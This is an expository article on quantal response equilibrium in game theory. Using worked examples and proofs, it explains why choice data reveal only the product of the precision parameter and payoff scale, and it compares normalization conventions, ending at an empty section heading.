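# Payoff Scale and Rationality Precision in Quantal Response Estimation: Why They Are Confounded and What Separates Them

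## Noisy choice in games and the precision parameter

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model of strategic behaviour in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but do not always choose the best. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, and experimental economists have since used it to explain why people in laboratory games depart from the predictions of standard theory. The model explains noisy play using the players' payoffs and a precision parameter, $\lambda$ (lambda), which sets how sharply choices respond to payoff differences.

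Anyone who estimates a quantal response model has to separate payoff scale from precision. A player who often picks the worse of two actions may be careless or may have little to lose. In the most common version of the model, choices alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Payoffs, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The running example is Game A, a two-player game that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) had laboratory subjects play in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*. The row player chooses Up (U) or Down (D), the column player chooses Left (L) or Right (R), and each cell shows the row player's payoff first.

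| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Row plays U with probability $p$, and Column plays L with probability $q$. An action's expected payoff is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities of the opponent's actions. For Row, U yields $9q$ and D yields $1-q$ in expectation, so U's expected payoff minus D's is $10q-1$. For Column, L yields $1-p$ and R yields $p$, so L's expected payoff minus R's is $1-2p$.

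In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither could gain by switching alone. Game A has no equilibrium in which both players choose a definite action, because Row wants to match (U with L, D with R) and Column wants to mismatch, so in every cell one of them would rather switch. Both must therefore randomize, and a payoff maximizer will randomize only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Setting the payoff differences $10q-1$ and $1-2p$ to zero gives the unique equilibrium, in which Row plays U with probability 0.5 and Column plays L with probability 0.1.

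Row's equilibrium probability of playing U depends only on Column's payoffs. If the 9 became a 90, Row would still play U half the time in equilibrium, and only Column's behaviour would change. Real players, however, choose an action more often when experimenters raise one of their payoffs from it in games of this kind. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, call this the "own payoff" effect and prove that, in a closely related matching game, it follows from any sufficiently well-behaved rule of noisy response.

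### The logit response rule

A quantal response is a rule by which a player chooses better actions more often, but not always. The usual choice is the logit rule. If a player's actions $1,\dots,J$ have expected payoffs $u_1,\dots,u_J$, the player chooses action $j$ with probability

$$P_j=\frac{e^{\lambda u_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{J}e^{\lambda u_k}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{P_j}{P_k}=\lambda\,(u_j-u_k).$$

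The second form is easier to interpret because it gives the log odds between two actions as precision times their payoff difference. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the choice probabilities.

At $\lambda=0$, payoffs have no effect and the player picks uniformly at random. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the probability of the best action goes to one and the rule approaches a best response. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the player chooses the better one 55% of the time at $\lambda=0.2$, 73% at $\lambda=1$ and 88% at $\lambda=2$. At any positive precision, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, whereas purely random errors are equally likely whatever their size.

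Some economists write the rule with an error rate $\mu=1/\lambda$ instead of precision. In reinforcement learning, the same quantity is called temperature.

### Where the noise comes from, and the unit of precision

The exponential form can look arbitrary. It follows, though, from a simple story about errors, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) set out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, an introduction to the subject. Suppose the player maximizes perfectly, but maximizes the wrong thing: a perceived payoff $u_j+\varepsilon_j/\lambda$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is a random error attached to action $j$. With two actions, the player chooses the first whenever

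$$\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1<\lambda(u_1-u_2).$$

Now let the errors be independent draws from the standard extreme-value distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-t})$ and whose density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $\Delta=u_1-u_2$. If $\varepsilon_1$ happens to equal $t$, the first action wins when $\varepsilon_2<t+\lambda\Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-t}e^{-\lambda\Delta})$. Averaging over $t$, and substituting $z=e^{-t}$ in the second step,

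$$P_1=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-t}\exp\!\left[-e^{-t}\left(1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}\right)\right]dt=\int_0^\infty e^{-z(1+e^{-\lambda\Delta})}\,dz=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}}.$$

That is the logit rule for two actions, and the same integral with more terms in the bracket gives the general formula. (The standard extreme-value distribution has a mean of about 0.58 rather than zero, but a shift common to all actions cancels.) Conversely, logit choice probabilities necessarily imply extreme-value errors, a result that the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits to the economist Daniel McFadden.

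The derivation shows what precision measures. Each $\varepsilon_j$ has variance $\pi^2/6$, so the difference of two has variance $\pi^2/3$. Dividing the errors by $\lambda$ divides their standard deviation by $\lambda$. In payoff units, then, the error in comparing two actions has standard deviation

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}\,\lambda}\approx\frac{1.81}{\lambda}.$$

The error is an amount of payoff, since the player adds it to payoffs, so $\lambda$ must have the unit "one over payoff". *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024), a detailed guide to fitting these models, describes precision as "denominated in units of inverse utility". A precision of 1 when payoffs are measured in dollars is therefore 0.01 when they are measured in cents, and an estimate reported without its unit means very little. The standard deviation of the errors is proportional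 to $1/\lambda$ and their variance to $1/\lambda^2$, although a footnote in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) says that the variance is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

The mathematics does not determine what the errors represent. They may be miscalculations of expected payoff, or they may be real parts of the player's utility that the analyst has left out, such as envy or altruism. In the second case the player makes no mistake, and the "noise" is only the analyst's ignorance. Bland and Turocy mention another way to derive the same formula, in which the player gets utility from randomizing, in proportion to the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the mixed strategy. All of these interpretations yield identical choice probabilities, so a high estimated $\lambda$ is not by itself evidence that the player reasons carefully.

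QRE gets its predictive content from the assumption that the errors are independent and identically distributed. Haile and colleagues proved that if the analyst drops either independence or identical distribution and lets the error distribution take any shape, QRE can reproduce any pattern of play in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. In a small example from the 2005 paper on regular QRE, two actions pay 1 and 2. The second carries no error, while the first carries an error of $+2$ with probability 0.9 and $-18$ otherwise, which averages zero. The player therefore picks the worse action nine times in ten. Such errors are implausible, and applied work almost always rules them out by assumption.

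### Quantal response equilibrium

So far we have taken expected payoffs as given, but in a game they depend on what the opponent does, and the opponent is noisy too. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities at which every player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities. Players make errors in choosing, but their beliefs about one another are correct. If the response rule is logit, the equilibrium is called a logit QRE. Formally, a QRE is a fixed point, because computing expected payoffs from its probabilities and applying the response rule gives the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a point always exists. They also proved that as the error in the logit version goes to zero, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria of the game, though not necessarily all of them.

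For Game A, with the same precision for both players, the conditions are

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(10q-1)}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(1-2p)}}.$$

These equations have no closed-form solution, but a spreadsheet can solve them by iteration. With $\lambda=1$ and a starting guess of $p=0.5$, the second equation gives $q=0.5$, and the first then gives $p=0.982$. Repeating the two steps gives successive values of $p$ of 0.853, 0.909 and 0.887, and the sequence settles at $p\approx0.894$ and $q\approx0.313$. This is the only solution, because Row's response rises with $q$ while Column's falls with $p$, so the two curves can cross only once.

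The solution is far from the Nash equilibrium of 0.5 and 0.1 because of Column's errors. Column plays L much more often than the Nash 10%, which gives U an advantage of $10(0.313)-1\approx2.13$ payoff units for Row, so Row mostly plays U. Column expects this and favours R, but R's advantage is less than 0.8 of a unit and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.81, so Column still plays L almost a third of the time.

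Other values of precision give the following equilibria.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of U | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.100 |

As precision increases, Row's probability of choosing U rises and then falls, so more precise play does not always look more decisive. If Row chooses U about 60% of the time, precision could be near 0.1 or near 10, and we can tell which only by looking at Column's choices as well.

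Repeated substitution converges at $\lambda=1$ but not at $\lambda=10$. Bland's textbook chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* works through a version of the game with 4 in place of 9 and recommends a safer method, which is to start from uniform play, always an equilibrium at $\lambda=0$, and trace the solutions in small steps as precision rises. Games with several Nash equilibria can have several QRE at one value of $\lambda$, and some of those lie on branches that this path never reaches.

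### Two estimation tasks

In most laboratory work, the payoffs are known because the experimenter chose them, and researchers estimate $\lambda$ from the observed choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood. Researchers compute the equilibrium for each candidate $\lambda$ and keep the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

Game A shows why this can work. Rearranging the two equilibrium conditions gives

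$$\lambda=\frac{\ln\left[p/(1-p)\right]}{10q-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda=\frac{\ln\left[q/(1-q)\right]}{1-2p}.$$

With $p=0.894$ and $q=0.313$ both expressions equal 1, up to rounding. With real frequencies the two will not agree this closely, and a common $\lambda$ is then a compromise between the players. A popular shortcut computes expected payoffs from the observed frequencies, as these formulas do, and fits the logit rule to them without solving for an equilibrium. Bland and Turocy found that the shortcut gives systematically different results from the full equilibrium method on the same data, and that the difference can be badly misleading in games whose equilibria involve randomizing. Game A is one of these, so a reader comparing two published values of $\lambda$ should check that both were estimated with the same method.

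Logit QRE can fit experimental data well. In their 2018 introduction, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey applied a single precision, 0.4, to two experiments by Cooper and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma, where standard theory predicts no cooperation, the model comes close to the observed cooperation rate of 20 to 25%. In a "battle of the sexes" coordination game, it predicts a probability of about 0.4 for the less preferred action, compared with an observed 0.37 and a Nash prediction of 0.25. They add that there is no general reason to expect the same precision to fit experiments with different subjects and payment rules.

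Calling the payoffs "known" is also slightly inaccurate, because the experimenter knows how much money each outcome pays, but the model uses utility. Treating the two as equal is an assumption, and the scale problem arises from it. Suppose two subjects are equally precise in utility terms, but a dollar is worth twice as much to one of them. That subject's estimated precision per dollar will be twice as high, and the choices can't show whether the difference comes from the value of money or from how carefully the subject chose. The curvature of utility matters as well. If utility were the square root of money, Row would weigh utilities of 3 and 1 in Game A instead of 9 and 1, which changes the game itself as well as its units. Bland adds a risk-aversion parameter to account for curvature in *Some more extensions to the logit quantal response equilibrium model*, and describes the extension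 as popular since Goeree, Holt and Palfrey used it in 2003.

The other task runs the opposite way: observe the play and infer the payoffs. This is inverse game theory, and it is the natural problem outside the laboratory, where an analyst might see bids in an auction but not what the goods are worth to the bidders. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tested several methods for it by hiding one payoff at a time in a set of two-by-two laboratory games and trying to recover it from the choices. For logit QRE the recovery is a matter of algebra. If the 9 in Game A were a hidden value $x$, Row's equilibrium condition would give

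$$\hat{x}=\frac{(1-q)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left[p/(1-p)\right]}{q}.$$

Estimates of this kind were more accurate than those that assumed Nash equilibrium, but they depend heavily on the value of $\lambda$ used in the formula. With the equilibrium frequencies above, the formula gives the correct value of 9 at $\lambda=1$, but 5.6 at $\lambda=2$ and 15.8 at $\lambda=0.5$. Noti could use a precision of 1.05, the value that best fitted the same set of games with all their payoffs known, but an analyst of field data has no such fit available.

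This exercise was a mild case because the known payoffs still fixed the units. When all of a player's payoffs are unknown, there is no known payoff to fix the units, and doubling every payoff while halving $\lambda$ leaves the player's choice probabilities unchanged.

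## Why choices reveal only precision times payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff by a positive factor and dividing $\lambda$ by the same factor, such as doubling payoffs and halving $\lambda$, leaves the logit choice probabilities unchanged. This holds in every finite game, with any number of players, and follows from the logit formula alone.

### The proof

Write $\bar u_{ij}$ for player $i$'s expected payoff from action $j$, given the other players' choice probabilities. Multiply every payoff of every player by a factor $c>0$. At the same choice probabilities, each expected payoff changes by the same factor $c$. Now divide $\lambda$ by $c$. The exponent in the logit formula becomes

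$$\frac{\lambda}{c}\cdot c\,\bar u_{ij}=\lambda\,\bar u_{ij},$$

which is what it was before, whatever the other players do. Each player therefore responds to the others exactly as before. A QRE is a fixed point of these responses, and identical responses have identical fixed points, so $(\lambda/c,\,cu)$ has the same set of equilibria as $(\lambda,u)$.

In a game with several equilibria, the usual rule for choosing among them does not separate precision from payoff scale. The rule follows the path of equilibria that starts from uniform play at $\lambda=0$. Multiplying all payoffs by $c$ leaves this path the same, except that the point formerly at $\lambda$ is now at $\lambda/c$.

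To see what choices do reveal, write payoffs as $u=sv$. The numbers $v$ are relative payoffs, such as those printed in Game A, and $s$ is the payoff scale that turns them into utility. With $\bar v_j$ for the average of $v$ from action $j$, the log odds between two actions are

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{P_k}=\lambda s\,(\bar v_j-\bar v_k).$$

An analyst who knows the relative payoffs and observes enough play can calculate the product $\lambda s$, called the *effective precision*, as long as the two averages differ. Choices identify this product, meaning that the model and unlimited data determine it uniquely, but they don't identify the precision $\lambda$ or the payoff scale $s$ separately.

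Statements that $\lambda$ *is* identified are nevertheless easy to find, and they can be correct. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a study of how large language models play games, states that choice data identify $\lambda$ in logit QRE when actions have distinct expected payoffs, because the logit function is strictly monotonic. This holds when the researchers wrote the payoff table themselves. If one action pays 2 points more than another and the player picks it 73% of the time, $\lambda$ must be 0.5 per point. If we instead knew that $\lambda$ was 0.5, we could infer from the 73% that the payoff difference is 2, but we cannot infer both from that one frequency.

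### Games A and C

Game C, from the same experiment as Game A, has every payoff four times as large. Row can earn 36 or 4 instead of 9 or 1, and Column can earn 4 instead of 1. Its equilibrium conditions are those of Game A with $4\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds Row plays U 894 times and Column plays L 313 times. The table gives the equilibrium for four combinations of game and precision, and the log-likelihood of those 1,000 rounds under each (higher is better).

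| Payoffs | $\lambda$ | Effective precision | Probability of U | Probability of L | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 1 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | −960 |
| Game C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | −960 |
| Game A | 4 | 4 | 0.742 | 0.126 | −1,151 |
| Game C | 1 | 4 | 0.742 | 0.126 | −1,151 |

An analyst who believes the subjects played Game A will report a precision of 1, while one who believes they played Game C will report 0.25. Both models fit the 1,000 rounds equally well, so the data cannot show which analyst has the payoffs right.

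Payoff scale does affect behaviour in the model. If $\lambda$ stays at 1 while the payoffs rise from Game A to Game C, the probability of U falls from 89% to 74% and that of L from 31% to 13%, both closer to the Nash values of 50% and 10%. Multiplying the payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by that constant, which is why the two are so hard to separate.

### Why more data of the same kind do not help

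Let $\ell(\lambda,s)$ be the log-likelihood of a set of choices when precision $\lambda$ and payoff scale $s$ are both unknown. Since choice probabilities depend only on the product $\lambda s$, $\ell(\lambda,s)=g(\lambda s)$ for some function $g$. The log-likelihood therefore forms a ridge over $\lambda$ and $s$, because it is flat along each curve $\lambda s=\text{constant}$ and changes only between curves.

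More observations make the ridge narrower but no less flat. Let $I$ be the Fisher information that one round of play carries about the effective precision, that is, how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak. For the pair $(\lambda,s)$, the information from $N$ rounds is

$$N I\begin{pmatrix}s^2&\lambda s\\ \lambda s&\lambda^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the determinant of the matrix is $s^2\lambda^2-(\lambda s)^2=0$ for every $N$. With a million rounds we would know $\lambda s$ to several decimal places and still know nothing about how it divides. New games do not help either if their payoffs are all in the same unknown unit, because the factor $c$ can then multiply every game at once.

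The problem can be easy to miss in practice because a numerical optimizer will usually return some pair of estimates, but which point on the ridge it reaches depends on where it started. Standard errors come from inverting the information matrix, which has no inverse here, so software returns an error message or an enormous number. A Bayesian analysis can hide the problem, because a proper prior always yields a proper posterior. Once the data have fixed the product, the posterior for how it divides between precision and scale is the one the prior already implied, so a narrow posterior for $\lambda$ may just reflect the prior.

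### How many scales are free

So far we have multiplied everyone's payoffs by a single factor, but the proof works for each player separately. If each player has a separate precision $\lambda_i$, we can multiply player $i$'s payoffs by $c_i$ and divide $\lambda_i$ by $c_i$ without changing any exponent. The factor $c_i$ can differ for each player, so a game with $n$ players has $n$ free scales.

If Row and Column have their own precisions and payoff scales but the relative payoffs are still those of Game A, the two formulas that gave $\lambda$ from the frequencies now give Row's effective precision, $\lambda_R s_R$, and Column's, $\lambda_C s_C$. If Row plays U 69% of the time and Column plays L 18% of the time, Row's effective precision is 1 and Column's is 4. These frequencies are the same whether Column is four times as precise as Row and plays for the same stakes, is equally precise and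 plays for four times the stakes, or is twice as precise and plays for twice the stakes.

Estimating two effective precisions from two choice frequencies also leaves no degrees of freedom to test the model's fit. Goeree and colleagues showed in 2005, for a close relative of Game A, that an analyst can reproduce any point in a rectangle of outcomes by choosing the two players' error rates. In Game A, the rectangle contains every outcome in which Row plays U more than half the time and Column plays L between 10% and 50% of the time. Player-specific precisions therefore guarantee a perfect fit to any outcome in the rectangle, but an outcome outside it would still count against the model.

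Most applications assume a common $\lambda$, so the ratio of the players' effective precisions must equal the ratio of their payoff scales. In the example, Column's stakes would have to be four times Row's. If we also knew Row's payoffs in utility terms, we would know Column's, and no free scale would remain. But this link between the players comes entirely from the assumption. If Column is in fact the more careful player, we will mistake the extra care for higher stakes.

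Assuming a "common precision" also requires choosing a payoff unit. McKelvey and Palfrey had to make this choice in their 1995 paper when they fitted an experiment by Jack Ochs, which used a version of Game A with 4 in place of 9 and converted points to money at different rates for the two players. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reproduces their calculation. At 1982 prices, a point is worth 0.2785 cents to Row and 1.1141 cents to Column, so a common precision with payoffs measured in cents makes Column four times as precise per point. For the first 16 rounds, the estimated precision is 1.85 with payoffs in cents, and the fitted equilibrium has U at 61.6% and L at 38.3%. If the players instead shared a precision per point, an equilibrium with L at 38.3% would need U at about 72.5%. Row played U 52.7% of the time, so neither version fits Row well, but they are clearly different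 models. Cents are the more natural choice if subjects cared about money, though that is also a judgement about utility.

In a zero-sum game, Column's payoffs are the negatives of Row's, so a factor that multiplies one player's payoffs also multiplies the other's. This leaves one free scale even if each player has a separate precision, so choices do reveal the ratio of the two precisions. However, the game must be zero-sum in utility. A game that is zero-sum only in money has two free scales if a dollar matters more to one player than to the other.

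Scale may not be the only thing missing. A zero-sum game in which the players have $m$ and $n$ actions yields $m+n-2$ independent log odds, but its payoff table has $mn$ entries. A three-by-three game thus gives four equations for nine unknowns. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) reduces the unknowns by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the two actions. The problem is then to find the weights $\theta$, and a rank condition says when the equations are varied enough to determine them. That analysis takes the temperature $\tau=1/\lambda$ as known. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop this assumption and write the equations as

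$$X\theta=\tau y,$$

where $y$ contains the log odds and $X$ depends on the features and the observed frequencies. If $(\theta,\tau)$ solves this system, so does $(k\theta,k\tau)$ for any $k>0$. The rank condition can pin down the relative sizes of the weights, but no game is rich enough to pin down their overall size. That takes a convention or outside information, such as a known length for $\theta$.

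### Constants are a separate matter

Analysts sometimes confuse rescaling a player's payoffs with adding an amount that does not depend on the player's own action. Suppose Row receives 5 extra units whenever Column plays L, whichever action Row takes. In Game A, Row's payoffs against L rise from 9 and 0 to 14 and 5. The expected payoffs of U and D both rise by $5q$, so the difference between them is still $10q-1$ and Row's behaviour does not change.

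We can add a separate constant to a player's payoffs for each combination of opponents' actions without changing the equilibrium. Choices therefore reveal only the payoff differences between a player's own actions, not the level of payoffs.

This freedom is less troublesome because it does not affect $\lambda$. We can set one of the player's payoffs to zero against each opponent action without changing the estimate of effective precision. But this does not fix the payoff scale, because zero times $c$ is still zero, so a model with a normalized "outside option" can still have a completely flat likelihood.

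The scale problem does not depend on the logit formula. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (Liu, Vuong and Xu, 2018) studies games in which each player either acts or does not. Inaction pays zero, and acting pays $\pi_i-U_i$, where $\pi_i$ depends on what the others do and $U_i$ is private information. The paper imposes no formula on the distribution of $U_i$. Even under conditions strong enough to recover almost everything, payoffs and the distribution are identified only up to a normalization of location and scale. This is because a player acts when expected $\pi_i$ is at least $U_i$, and multiplying both sides by a positive number or adding a constant to both does not change that comparison.

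### Which response rules have the problem

Any rule in which players add random errors to payoffs has it. In the 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues, the player chooses the first of two actions with probability

$$P_1=F\!\left(\frac{\bar u_1-\bar u_2}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $F$ is the distribution function of the difference between the two errors. Logit takes $F$ to be logistic. Probit, the other standard choice, takes it to be normal. In either case, multiplying $\mu$ and the payoffs by the same number changes nothing.

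We can still test the theory without knowing the scale. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) derives inequalities that must hold across a series of games under any error distribution that is the same in every game. With two actions, if an action's expected advantage is higher in one game than in another, the action must not be less common there. Multiplying all the payoffs in all the games by $c$ cannot reverse such a comparison. In the paper's data from matching-pennies games like Game A, the test rejected QRE for the pooled subjects but failed to reject it for over half of the subjects individually. A subject who passes has behaved consistently with some quantal response, but the test tells us nothing about that subject's precision.

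The best-known rule that escapes the scale problem is the Luce power rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

$$P_j=\frac{\bar u_j^{\,\lambda}}{\sum_k \bar u_k^{\,\lambda}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{P_j}{P_k}=\lambda\ln\frac{\bar u_j}{\bar u_k}.$$

Multiplying payoffs by $c$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $c^\lambda$, which cancels. Choices therefore depend on payoff ratios, and $\lambda$ has no unit, so an analyst who knows payoffs only up to scale can still estimate it. Goeree and colleagues derive the rule from errors that multiply payoffs instead of adding to them. Their motivation is that a 25-cent error is unlikely when pennies are at stake but common when hundreds of dollars are.

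However, the Luce rule depends on where the payoff scale's zero is set. The table compares the two rules, both with $\lambda=1$, for a choice between two actions.

| Payoffs | Probability of better action, logit | Probability of better action, Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 8 and 4 (multiplied by 4) | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 12 and 11 (10 added) | 0.73 | 0.52 |

In Game A, a Luce exponent of 1 gives an equilibrium with U at 75% and L at 25%, and Game C has the same equilibrium. Adding 1 to every payoff in Game A raises L to about 42% and happens to leave U at 75%, even though every payoff difference is the same and so nobody's incentives have changed in the ordinary sense. The Luce rule also requires positive expected payoffs, and we cannot fix a game with losses by adding a large constant without changing the predictions. Utilities generally have no natural zero, though laboratory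 payments do if we leave out the show-up fee and whatever else the subject owns.

The Luce rule still leaves an ambiguity of this type. It is the logit rule applied to the logarithm of payoffs, so any factor that multiplies the logarithm trades off against $\lambda$. Raising payoffs to a power introduces such a factor. If a person chooses between sure sums of money $m$ and values them at $m^{1-r}$, choices reveal only $\lambda(1-r)$, and we cannot separate a precise person with sharply diminishing marginal utility from a less precise one whose utility is proportional to money. The confounding is less complete in games, where payoffs are averaged over opponents' actions, because averaging $m^{1-r}$ generally gives a different result from averaging $m$ and then raising it to the power $1-r$.

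Curved utility also causes a problem under logit, but for a different reason. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, use the same form, $m^{1-r}$, for a game with prizes between 10 and 370. They observe that changing $r$ changes the payoff scale and so effectively rescales the error. For instance, the utility gap between the best and worst prizes is 360 when $r=0$ but only about 16 when $r=0.5$. They rescaled utilities to correct for this. Without such a correction, a change in estimated risk aversion will shift estimated precision even if subjects are equally careful.

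Friedman (2022) proved in *Stochastic Equilibria* that no response rule can leave behaviour unchanged both when a constant is added to every payoff and when every payoff is multiplied by a positive constant, provided that raising one action's payoff, with the others fixed, always makes that action more likely. Take two actions with payoffs of 2 and 1, and suppose first that adding a constant never changes behaviour. Multiplying the payoffs by 4 gives 8 and 4, which must produce the same behaviour as 5 and 1, since subtracting 3 from both has no effect. The multiplication therefore has the same effect as raising the better payoff from 2 to 5, so the better action becomes more likely. Now suppose instead that multiplying never changes behaviour. Adding 10 to the original payoffs gives 12 and 11, which must produce the same behaviour as 2 and about 1.83, since dividing both by 6 has no effect.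 The addition therefore has the same effect as raising the worse payoff, so the better action becomes less likely.

Friedman also shows that a rule unaffected by adding a constant to all payoffs and *almost* unaffected by rescaling them must be almost unaffected by payoff differences, so players choose nearly at random. Changing the distribution of additive errors therefore can't make scale nearly irrelevant while keeping choices responsive to payoffs.

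### The contrast with Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium does not depend on the scale of payoffs or on constants added to them. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows that a transformation replacing each payoff with a function of that payoff preserves the Nash equilibria of every game if and only if it multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive factor and adds constants that depend only on the opponents' actions. The factor can differ between players, and nothing else has to change to compensate for it. A best response depends on which action pays more, so an advantage of a cent leads to the same choice as an advantage of a thousand dollars. Under logit, the size of the advantage matters because choices depend on how large it is relative to the player's error.

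An analyst who assumes Nash play cannot learn the payoff scale either, because rescaling all payoffs does not change the Nash equilibria. Under logit, rescaling payoffs does change predicted behaviour, but changing precision by the same factor has the same effect.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, call the dependence on scale problematic because, in standard theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive factor or adding a constant should not change the behaviour it implies. They add that QRE still makes sense if people play differently when payoffs are larger. The objection is weaker if we treat $\lambda$ as a quantity with a unit, because changing the unit of utility then also changes the value of $\lambda$ and leaves the implied behaviour the same. It still applies when someone uses a $\lambda$ from one game in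 another, or fits a single $\lambda$ to several experiments, because both assume that utility has the same unit throughout.

A model can have random play without depending on payoff scale. In Friedman's alternative to QRE, noisy belief equilibrium, players hold random beliefs about what their opponents will do and choose the best response to those beliefs. In games like Game A, this model can produce the same departures from Nash as QRE. Yet multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant has no effect on predicted play, because the errors are in beliefs, which are probabilities and have no payoff unit.

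## Choosing a normalization and reading the estimates

Because choices depend only on the product of precision and payoff scale, an analyst who wants a separate number for each has to fix one of them by a convention that econometricians call a normalization. The analyst can set the size of the noise, the length of the payoff vector, or the value of a dollar to one, or set the utilities of two outcomes to 0 and 1. All four fit the data equally well, but they give different values of $\lambda$ and make different mistakes likely.

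### A prize of unknown value

Take Game A again, but suppose the analyst does not know Row's payoffs. Where the table had a 9, Row wins a theatre ticket, and where it had Row's 1, Row wins \$2 in cash. In the other two cells Row gets nothing. Let $a$ be the utility of the ticket and $b$ the utility of the \$2, both measured from the utility of getting nothing. Row's log odds of playing U are then

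$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda a\,q-\lambda b\,(1-q).$$

One game gives one equation, which is too few for the two unknowns $\lambda a$ and $\lambda b$. The experimenter therefore adds a second treatment in which Column's payoffs are four times as large and Row's are unchanged. Column now plays L less often, so Row responds to different odds. Suppose Row plays U 89.4% of the time and Column plays L 31.3% of the time in the first treatment, and that these figures are 69.0% and 18.0% in the second. The two equations are

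$$0.313\,\lambda a-0.687\,\lambda b=2.13,\qquad 0.180\,\lambda a-0.820\,\lambda b=0.80,$$

and their solution is $\lambda a=9$ and $\lambda b=1$. The table shows how each normalization splits these two products.

| Normalization | Ticket | \$2 | $\lambda$ | Standard deviation of the error in comparing two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set to one | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Payoff vector of length one | 0.994 | 0.110 | 9.06 | 0.20 |
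| A dollar worth one | 18 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.63 |
| Nothing worth 0, ticket worth 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 9 | 0.20 |

Row behaves identically in every line, yet $\lambda$ ranges from 0.5 to 9.06.

### What speaks for each choice

Setting the noise to one is standard in discrete-choice econometrics, which models how people choose among options such as products or travel routes. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* describes the usual practice of setting the scale parameter to 1 and estimating the utility coefficients. This convention doesn't require the game to involve money and gives no outcome a special role, but it makes every reported payoff depend on the noise. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes the coefficients as effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. A 9 for the ticket therefore means the ticket is worth a lot compared with whatever else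 affects Row's choices.

"Noise of one" is also ambiguous. In the logit model it usually means $\lambda=1$, so the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1.81. An analyst who instead sets that standard deviation to one would report 4.96 for the ticket and 0.55 for the cash.

Fixing the length of the payoff vector is convenient when payoffs are a weighted sum of many features and none of them is a natural unit. The length is the square root of the sum of squares, here $\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\approx9.06$ before normalization, and it depends on the units of the features. If the vector holds a coefficient per ticket and a coefficient per dollar, these are 9 and 0.5 in noise units, and the precision is 9.01. If the analyst measures money in hundreds of dollars, the second coefficient becomes 50 and the precision becomes 50.8, even though the choices are the same.

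Setting the value of a dollar to one gives the most readable numbers, because the ticket is then worth \$18 and $\lambda$ is a precision per dollar. Money becomes the numeraire, the unit in which the analyst measures the other payoff components. The software guide *utility models* calls this "willingness-to-pay space", in contrast to "preference space", where the noise is fixed. The analyst must be confident that money matters to the player and that the data measure its effect well. With 1,000 rounds in each treatment of the ticket example, the standard error of $\lambda b$ is about 41% of its value, while that of $\lambda a$ is about 15%. Precision per dollar has the larger error because its estimate comes from the cash prize alone.

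Valuing the ticket at \$18 also assumes that utility is proportional to money. The choices show that the ticket has nine times the utility of \$2. If utility were the square root of money, the ticket would be worth \$162.

Setting two outcomes to 0 and 1 avoids that assumption, which is why it suits models with risk aversion. Goeree and colleagues used it for the rescaling in their 2002 study, where the utility of a prize $x$ between 10 and 370 was

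$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}-10^{1-r}}{370^{1-r}-10^{1-r}}.$$

The worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1 for every value of the risk-aversion parameter $r$, so changing $r$ alters the curvature of the utility function but not its range. However, the unit of utility depends on the set of prizes. If a later experiment adds a better prize and the analyst assigns it utility 1, the utility of the old best prize falls below 1 and $\lambda$ rises, even if subjects have the same tastes and choose just as carefully.

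### Conventions and assumptions

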